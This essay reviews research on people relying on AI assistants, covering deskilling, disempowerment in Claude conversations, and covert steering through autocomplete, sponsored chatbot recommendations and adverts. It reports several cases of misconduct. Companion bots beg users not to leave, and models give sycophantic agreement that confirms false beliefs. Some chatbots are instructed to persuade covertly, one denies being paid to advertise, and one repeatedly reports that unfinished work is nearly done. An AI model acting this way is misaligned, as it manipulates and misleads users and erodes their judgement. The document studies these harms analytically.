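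Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About three-quarters of these people had repeated that they were leaving, and 43% had answered politely, some of them to reassure a chatbot that had just begged them not to go.

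An extra minute and a half is not dependence, though, and these people had met the companion only a quarter of an hour earlier. Anyone curious about the "one more thing" also had to write back to find out what it was. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that used them clumsily might lose the users it was trying to keep. If it wanted people to depend on it for years, it would probably do better to offer a useful, agreeable product.

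The audit doesn't prove that anyone planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model could have learned to reply this way from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. But Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave like this. If a company tracks how long people stay and leaves such replies in place, it is fostering reliance even if it didn't plan them.

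### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments with chatbots give little evidence of how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrub (*reality distortion*). It might press her into putting jobs before conservation, although she doesn't rank them that way (*value judgement distortion*). Or she might be short of time and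 send a public comment drafted by the AI that misstates her position (*action distortion*). An AI can do any of this without bad intentions, and Sharma and colleagues think that one that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her "however well-intentioned" it is.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. They also rated four *amplifying factors* that might make the effects more likely. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines definitions from the paper with approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the research.

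| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
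| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

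Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk varied greatly by topic, with moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. An average over all conversations hides these differences because roughly 40% of the conversations involved software.

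Claude often gave users a verdict or a complete script, usually because they had asked for one. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to an ex. Reality distortion came most often from sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed, and much less often from outright invention. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because people also give up their judgement voluntarily and the model goes along with it.

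Among people whose conversations showed moderate or severe signs of dependency, some asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Most had some human support, but with gaps that the AI seemed to fill. About a quarter had no other support or had rejected it. This fits the worry that people rely most on an assistant when they have nobody else to check its advice with, but it doesn't show whether the assistant had replaced anyone in their lives.

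Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. False alarms by the rating model could instead make them too high.

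The ratings warrant some caution. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a generous test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every case "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

The study also rated each conversation separately, but dependence builds up over many. Someone who asks forty sensible questions a day and follows every answer might look fine in each conversation. Ruth's honest assistant would probably never appear in these figures, though it influences nearly everything she does. The results come from one company's users in a single week, and other assistants may attract different people and answer them differently.

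### What users approve of, and whether the problem is growing

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. More people were talking about relationships and other personal matters by the end, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

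The rise may reflect a change in who gives feedback more than a change in how people use AI. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations and 50 of them, or 5%, are worrying. If the model improves and 300 complaints about simple failures disappear, the same 50 conversations make up 7.1% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

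In the same feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or value judgements, often with regret. But people who had apparently taken on false beliefs went on approving. Ratings given afterwards are therefore much less useful for detecting false beliefs that users still hold than for detecting messages they regret sending.

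If developers trained directly on these ratings, they would probably encourage disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a more typical preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the model favoured. Choosing answers by its scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result counts against the idea that training on preferences always pushes a model towards fostering dependence. It also suggests that ordinary training won't remove the problem without a specific effort.

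### Reasons to rely on an AI

High approval may also mean that people have good reason to want what they are getting. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and that users' ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Children follow their parents' guidance, and some adults freely enter relationships where they give up authority. Sunstein's defence of people who decide to leave a tedious choice to an AI also applies here.

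This defence of deference seems strongest when people can judge the AI's record. Someone who lets an assistant choose her energy supplier can compare her bills, but someone who asks whether her husband is a narcissist has no similar way to check the answer. Conversations about relationships, where mistakes often stay hidden, have the highest rates of disempowerment potential.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* gives the best account of why daily chatbot users keep going back. For this study, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent time with 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025, most of them daily users. The main participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. They most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives.

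One participant, a business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda, had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to prepare the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot. She also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, and felt that it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Other participants also dismissed errors. An American medical student, misled by a made-up figure while getting investment advice, said a chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable".

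Many of these people didn't trust AI but thought its benefits were worth its mistakes, so they don't fit the picture of users flattered into trusting a machine. They also worried about dependence. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". But he and the others did not plan to change how they used AI.

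The study shows how people explain their own reliance, and Beacock and colleagues call the gains "perceived". Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. Because the study recruited daily users, it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. Validation may also have produced some of the confidence participants described. A musician called Sheilagh said that her AI reminded her of "all the good things that I possess", which might be true encouragement or the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured, and the two would feel much the same to her.

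Longer trials give some reason to doubt the benefits. Phang and colleagues, in a 2025 project by OpenAI and MIT, included a randomised trial of how chatbot use affects emotional wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues also cite two other 2025 trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which followed people through sustained use of AI and found no clear long-term benefits to wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues did find that people readily follow an AI's personal advice, so people may keep taking advice that does not make them happier. But advice can increase someone's agency without improving their wellbeing. Rhonda, for example, might say that leaving a cult was worth it even if she was no happier a month later.

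People whose lives were unstable gained the most. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She described her chatbot as an adviser and a "big sister", and said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends, used AI mainly to save time at work and felt it had made a much smaller difference.

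Angela may have gained more because she had more problems to solve. She may also have valued the chatbot so highly because she had few people left to ask. A friend, she said, "used to be my ChatGPT". By her account, the chatbot did not cause her isolation, so her reliance began more like the diabetic's than like that of a man whose companion app keeps him at home. That could change if using the chatbot makes her less likely to find another friend, and only a study that followed people like her for much longer could show whether it does.

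## Whether reliance weakens the ability to choose

Someone who stops using an AI assistant after ten years gets her decisions back, but she may no longer be good at making them. Brendan McCord argues in *Brave New Nudge*, his Cosmos Institute essay, that this could happen even with an honest assistant whose advice is excellent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's judgement grows when they use it and weakens when they don't.
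2. A good choice engine makes it unnecessary for them to use it.
3. The more the engine outperforms a person, the more rational it is for her to defer to it.
4. Therefore she stays free to opt out, but gradually loses the ability to use that freedom well.

Premise 1 comes from Mill, who wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Unlike Mill's argument that people know their own situation best, this premise applies even when the engine has better information. A woman who compares the price, safety and running costs of several cars and then buys the wrong one has still practised working out what she cares about. If she accepts the engine's choice, she gets a better car without the practice. McCord grants that doing this once makes no difference, but he worries about someone who does it for every important choice over ten years.

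The premise is plausible, but the comparison with muscles overstates how reliably practice improves choice. People learn from choices mainly by seeing the results, and someone who picks one career never sees how the other would have gone. Mill was also criticizing people who follow custom, and he denied that they were choosing at all. By that standard, a man who has always bought the same make of car as his father loses little when he starts using a recommendation engine instead. The argument applies better to people who used to think hard about their choices, and to children who would otherwise have learned to.

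McCord distinguishes *agency*, the capacity to get what one wants, from *autonomy*, which is deciding for oneself what to want. He thinks an engine can increase agency while eroding autonomy. The daily chatbot users in the study by Beacock and colleagues felt better able to shape their lives. McCord could accept this finding without giving up his argument.

### The ratchet

McCord calls the process a ratchet, because deferring weakens a person's judgement and so gives her more reason to defer. Suppose Owen makes 100 decisions a year and would get 75 right alone, while an AI would get 85 right. He always defers to it, and the number he would get right alone falls by two each year. After five years that number is 65, while the AI still gets 85 right. Giving up the AI would have meant 10 fewer right decisions a year at the start, but it would now mean 20 fewer, and after *t* years it would mean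 10 + 2*t* fewer.

The decline also lowers the standard the AI has to meet. At the start, Owen would have done better alone if the AI's accuracy had dropped below 75%. Five years later, it could drop to 66% and he would still have a reason to stay. A company could therefore make the product much worse, perhaps to favour sponsors, without giving him a reason to leave. McCord similarly warns that a manipulative engine exploits the habit of deferring to a good one.

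Owen still gains overall, though, if we count only right decisions. Over the five years with the AI, he makes 50 more than he would have made alone. If he then loses the AI and regains his skill at two points a year, he falls short by 10 in the first year, then by 8, 6, 4 and 2, a total of 30. McCord says that Sunstein's framework doesn't distinguish a person who does well through her own judgement from one who does well through an engine's. But someone who cares only about welfare can distinguish them by asking how each would manage if the engine failed. That person would still overlook the loss of autonomy, which would matter to McCord even if the engine never failed.

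Growing dependence isn't inevitable either. If Owen made 20 of his 100 decisions alone, he would get about two fewer right each year. That small loss would be worth accepting if the practice was enough to keep his skill at 75%.

### Who defines good judgement

To correct people's biases, someone has to decide which of their choices are biased. McCord adds that when a choice engine decides this, people experience the result as self-improvement. Suppose a man eats sensibly all day, then finishes a packet of biscuits at ten in the evening. If the engine treats this as a failure of self-control and steers him away from the biscuits, he may feel he is becoming more rational when he is only becoming more like the engine's model of a rational person.

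McCord calls this *constitutional drift*, meaning that the system takes over setting the person's priorities. The drift compounds because the preferences that the engine learns from next year will partly reflect this year's advice. Eventually the man's wants and the engine's recommendations determine each other. This could happen even to someone who still reasons well.

McCord's claim that the engine necessarily decides what counts as a bias seems too strong, since the engine could ask the man whether he minds about the biscuits. But after the engine has steered him for years, his answer might be no more independent than Elena's approval of her quieter life.

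McCord makes the related claim that an AI can't simply gather the scattered knowledge that Hayek valued, because much of it doesn't exist until people make choices, live with the results and adjust. For example, a café owner who picks her own suppliers may discover that one baker will deliver early on market days if she asks. If an AI picks the suppliers for every café, perhaps no owner will ask the baker and find this out.

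*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model of this effect. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and adds a little to shared medical knowledge. An AI that gives her the diagnosis helps the patient but adds nothing to that knowledge. If doctors then make less effort, the shared knowledge gets worse, and so does the AI's advice, which draws on it. But in the model, knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional rules could keep them making the effort.

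The model therefore supports McCord's claim that the loss can compound, but it doesn't show that the loss must compound. An engine that recorded the results of its recommendations would also produce some new knowledge, though its owner might not share it.

### Whether AI stops people learning

McCord cites *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) as early evidence for the ratchet. In the experiment, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. Some classes practised with their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a version with safeguards. Teachers had supplied this version with correct solutions and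 common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with only books, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the safeguarded version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, so the safeguards removed nearly all of the harm but didn't help students learn more than they would with books. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the students with books averaged about 32 out of 100 in the exam, and the ordinary chatbot lowered that by about five marks.

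Bastani and colleagues think the ordinary chatbot harmed students mainly because they used it as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" It may also have taught them mistakes, since it gave correct answers only about half the time. Because these students were learning new material, the experiment shows that AI can stop a skill from forming, which supports McCord's worry about a generation that grows up with choice engines. It doesn't show that adults lose skills they already have.

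Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on skills that most had learned at school. In the largest of three experiments, they analysed results from 585 people who solved three easy fraction problems alone and then 11 more of increasing difficulty. Some could use GPT-5 for those 11. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three final problems. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

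An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded weak participants may have exaggerated it. In a reading test, people who had just lost the AI got 76% of the questions right, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped 8%, compared with 1% for the others.

In the largest experiment, performance varied with how people had used the AI. The 61% of those with access who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. But people chose how to use it, and those who ignored it did better than the group that never had it, so they may have been more able or more determined.

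Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just had more practice, and the others may have become less willing to make an effort, especially since there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

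*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence of such harm when participants did a task with or without AI and then answered questions about it without help. People with less education scored modestly better if they had used AI earlier. But the questions concerned the task they had just done, so participants could reuse what the AI had told them, whereas those in Liu and colleagues' experiments had to solve new problems. In a programming trial by Shen and Tamkin, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises, people with access to AI did end up with a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar software library.

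### Whether experts lose skills they have

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after, on days when it was off.

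The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the clinics' mix of patients and workload had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, so examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the clinics introduced it. This suggests that one or both of these changes caused part of the fall, though the doctors may also have become less watchful with the AI on.

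A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, this final rate was no real improvement on their starting rate.

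Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, which may mean they never relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

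Owen's loss of two points a year is therefore a guess. The real loss could be faster, or there could be none. How quickly skill returns also matters. If he could recover all of it in a month, leaving the AI would put him at a disadvantage only for that month, and the ratchet would have little effect on him.

### Judgement about one's own life

All these studies measure narrow skills, such as solving fractions, understanding a text or spotting a polyp, where someone else can check the answer. None measures judgement about one's own life, which is the main subject of McCord's argument. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has to settle what matters to her as well as predict what will happen, and no one has a correct answer to check her decision against. Sharma and colleagues found people asking Claude for verdicts on their relationships, but they couldn't tell from their data whether those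 people had become worse at reaching their own.

The most relevant of the narrow results is probably that people gave up more easily in the reading test. Thinking through a hard personal decision also requires staying with a question that has no quick answer. But skipping a reading question with nothing at stake is very different from refusing to think about one's marriage.

A better test would randomly assign some people to use an AI assistant for personal decisions for a year, then remove it and compare how the two groups approached a new choice. Since the researchers couldn't mark the choices right or wrong, they could record whether people looked for information that might change their minds, and whether they noticed when a recommendation ignored something they had said they cared about.

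### Delegation and the division of labour

Not every unused skill is a loss. A woman who has never repaired a boiler or drawn up a will is no less free for it, and if she did everything herself she would have time for little else. When she hires a plumber, she still decides whether she wants a new boiler, whom to trust and whether the bill looks reasonable. But an assistant that advises her on everything can take over those decisions too, and even help her judge its own advice. The fact that hiring a plumber leaves her free therefore doesn't show that relying on such an assistant would.

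When labour is divided, somebody also normally keeps the skill. If her plumber retires, another one can do the work. If everybody gave the same decisions to the same AI, there might be nobody left who was good at making them. For questions about what she values, no specialist could ever keep the skill for her.

A similar reply is that GPS cost sailors the ability to navigate by the stars but disempowered no one, because they could still decide where to go. Losing a skill matters more when its replacement can fail or when other abilities depend on it. Bastani and colleagues mention that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Liu and colleagues argue that algebra and critical reasoning depend on fractions and reading, which may look easy to delegate.

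Most people can do without knowing how to navigate by the stars. The ability to judge what they want is harder to give up, because they need it to decide which other skills to give up and when to stop trusting a tool. The comparison with GPS therefore removes the worry about most of the skills that AI might replace, but not about this ability.

### Freed attention and engines that teach

Delegating some choices can also free attention for more important ones. If an engine picks Owen's insurance and phone contract, he may have a spare evening to think about whether to move abroad. None of the experiments above tests this, but the possibility points to a gap in McCord's argument. Owen seems fairly safe delegating small choices as long as he keeps making the large ones himself. He loses little if practice at small choices doesn't improve judgement about large ones, and if judgement does carry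 over between them, making the large ones can keep him in practice.

But people also bring large choices to an AI, as they did in the Claude conversations about relationships. Large choices are rare, so they may give people too little practice at choosing, and children have to begin with small ones.

Designers could also build an engine that teaches. The safeguards in the Turkish experiment show that design makes a difference, and there is some evidence that teaching can do more than prevent harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which an AI recommended exercises. People did better on their own afterwards if it had explained why one option was better than another than if it had only justified its recommendation. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage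 their own learning when its rules prohibited it from supplying answers. (Tools that improve people's own skill at deciding are *boosts*, which a later section discusses.)

If such an engine raised Owen's skill by one point a year, he would get 80% right on his own after five years, and leaving the engine would lower his accuracy by 5 points instead of 20. This is the most damaging reply to McCord because it contradicts premise 2. An engine can be good without making judgement unnecessary, so McCord has not shown that a good engine must weaken its users.

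People may not want to use an assistant that makes them do the work, though. Most people with AI in Liu and colleagues' largest experiment asked mainly for answers, and a company that offered such an assistant could lose users to one that didn't. McCord expects people with strong habits of deliberation to use engines as tools and others to hand over their judgement, making the capacity for self-rule more unequal. The difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers fits this prediction. But Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that the effects varied between different kinds of students, and in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* it was the less educated who gained after using AI.

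Teaching people to run their lives would also be harder than teaching them maths. A maths tutor's hints lead to an answer that any teacher would accept. An engine that taught Owen to choose a career well would need some standard for choosing well, and he might get better at reaching conclusions that met that standard. The engine could reduce this risk by teaching him general habits, such as asking what would change his mind, and by letting him decide how much a high salary matters.

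## Whether people would notice

People can guard against an assistant that steers them or weakens their judgement only if somebody notices, and they could notice several different things. Suppose Tom lives in a city that is voting on a tram line, and his assistant puts the favourable news first. He might notice that it is steering him, and in which direction. He might work out how much difference this made, and whether he would otherwise have voted no. Or he might realise that it is doing the same to everyone else who uses it.

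Tom could notice any of these and miss the others. He might suspect a slant but guess its direction wrongly. If he knew the direction, he might still not know how he would have voted without the assistant. And if he understood his own case perfectly, he would still know little about the referendum, because he sees only his own screen.

### Slanted autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people notice a slant in text that an AI suggests as they type. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants and followed plans registered in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A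 second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could accept each one with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

People who wrote with a slanted AI autocomplete moved almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

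In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks beforehand and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted their views in the direction of the slant, while those who wrote alone did not. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same kind of shift among 1,506 people writing about social media. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication, but the effect doesn't depend on one topic or one model.

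Most of the people who had AI help rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", although the researchers had made them one-sided. Some may have been right that they weren't influenced. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point and the rest not at all, but nobody can tell which half a given person was in.

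Each suggestion may well have been reasonable on its own, but the slant came from the arguments that were left out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) may help explain why people miss this. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluate and develop what the AI presents. Someone can do that carefully without ever asking what is missing, as the tenant did when improving the paragraph about the boiler.

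Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and that a warning might have to appear beside each suggestion. The experiments measured only short-term effects. The shift might fade, as the attitude changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' work mostly did within months, but someone who uses autocomplete every day would keep getting new suggestions.

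### Sponsored books

Shopping experiments can measure more precisely whether people notice, because the researchers know which products the AI was promoting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive it. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average.

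Some people used a search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. For one group, the chatbot put sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. For a second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. A third group used the persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and a fourth used a version that also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

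Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. "Detection accuracy" in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and could choose again after the researchers explained the experiment.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
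|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who took a sponsored book, yet only 22.3% of its users reported any bias. Those who did identified the favoured books with 80.1% accuracy. People who suspected bias in the search results identified the favoured books only 24.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

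When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, it praised the sponsored books in a less one-sided way, and its success rate fell by about 20 points. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that stronger steering is easier to spot. But the concealed version still sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of the search page, and 85% of its users reported no bias.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, but the paper's standard errors are consistent with anything from a rise of about 1 point in the sponsored books' share to a fall of about 12. The researchers also ran the labelled and unlabelled groups a few weeks apart, which somewhat weakens the comparison. Even a 12-point fall would have left the sponsored books' share far higher than in the search group.

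The "Sponsored" label may have failed because it marked the sponsored book without showing that the chatbot had talked down the others. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot had added doubts and caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics.

Someone who noticed that a book was promoted would still not know whether the chatbot had changed her choice. Of every 100 people who talked to the persuading chatbot, about 61 took a sponsored book, and about 22 would presumably have taken one after an ordinary search. A buyer can't tell from her own experience whether she is one of the 22 or one of the other 39.

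### Adverts inside answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots that worked adverts into replies to everyday requests, such as a diet plan or a cover letter. The 179 participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled ones. Between 67% and 88% of those shown adverts noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the links were references, and one thought the chatbot had named Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

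About half of the participants shown labelled adverts missed the label. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts as more credible and more helpful than GPT-4o without any. These ratings are rough, because each group had only about 30 people. The chatbots also advertised at every opportunity, which should have made the adverts easier to notice. Very few people clicked on the label. More asked the chatbot itself, but that is a poor safeguard. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

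Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that OpenAI was introducing adverts in ChatGPT in spring 2026, but said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. If OpenAI keeps to that, ChatGPT's users will face something more like the search page than the persuading chatbot.

### Defaults that work in the open

Critics of nudging often assume that people who noticed a nudge would resist it. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with advance directives, in which people say which treatments they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with some answers already ticked. For some people the ticked answers favoured comfort,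 and for others they favoured prolonging life even if that meant more pain.

The researchers told some participants about the default before they filled in the form. They told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. *Warning* (Hagmann, 2014), a talk on the same experiment, shows part of the wording, which said that another group had the opposite answers already ticked. Participants therefore had no reason to read the default as advice, which some of the employees in the pension plan seem to have done. Yet Loewenstein and colleagues found that the effect of the defaults persisted.

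This doesn't show that people were unable to resist. They could have changed every answer, and their answers had no real consequences. Like Mary with her health plan, many may have had no settled view, and so no reason to prefer a different box.

Defaults that go against what people want may be different. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) links disclosing such defaults to *reactance*, the irritation people feel when they think someone is pushing them. People who felt more of it were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes. The evidence is slight, but disclosure plausibly helps most when a person already disagrees with the nudge. An AI that steered people mainly where they had no firm opinion could therefore disclose every nudge and lose little influence.

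Warnings may also fail because they don't help people work out how much to correct. If Tom learns that his assistant favours the tram, he could discount everything it told him or only a little of it. To choose well, he would need to know how much the assistant had changed his mind, but people seem to be bad at estimating what an AI has done for them, even when nobody is hiding anything.

### Misjudging what the AI did

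The clearest example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

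These figures are weak evidence about today's tools. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, it estimated that AI made ten of the original programmers 18% faster and 47 new programmers 4% faster. Both margins of error include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, for reasons covered later in this section. It thinks the true gain was probably larger. The first trial still shows that programmers could be wrong about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down, even after months of direct experience.

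In a later survey by METR (2026), the median estimate of the speed-up from AI was threefold. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier mistake in mind. If so, people can learn to distrust their impressions, though their new estimates may still be inaccurate.

People can misjudge the quality of their work as well as its speed. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people logic questions from the American law school entrance test and offered extra pay for accurate estimates of their own scores. WBUR (2026) reports that those who used AI scored about three points higher on 20 questions, but overestimated their scores by about four points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users asked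 ChatGPT only once per question, and those who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), however, found that people underestimated themselves on average. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test worth six points, and they beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with it. The differences between the five groups were not significant. So AI doesn't make people overrate themselves in every setting. It may do so mainly when it produces the answers and people have to judge work they barely took part in.

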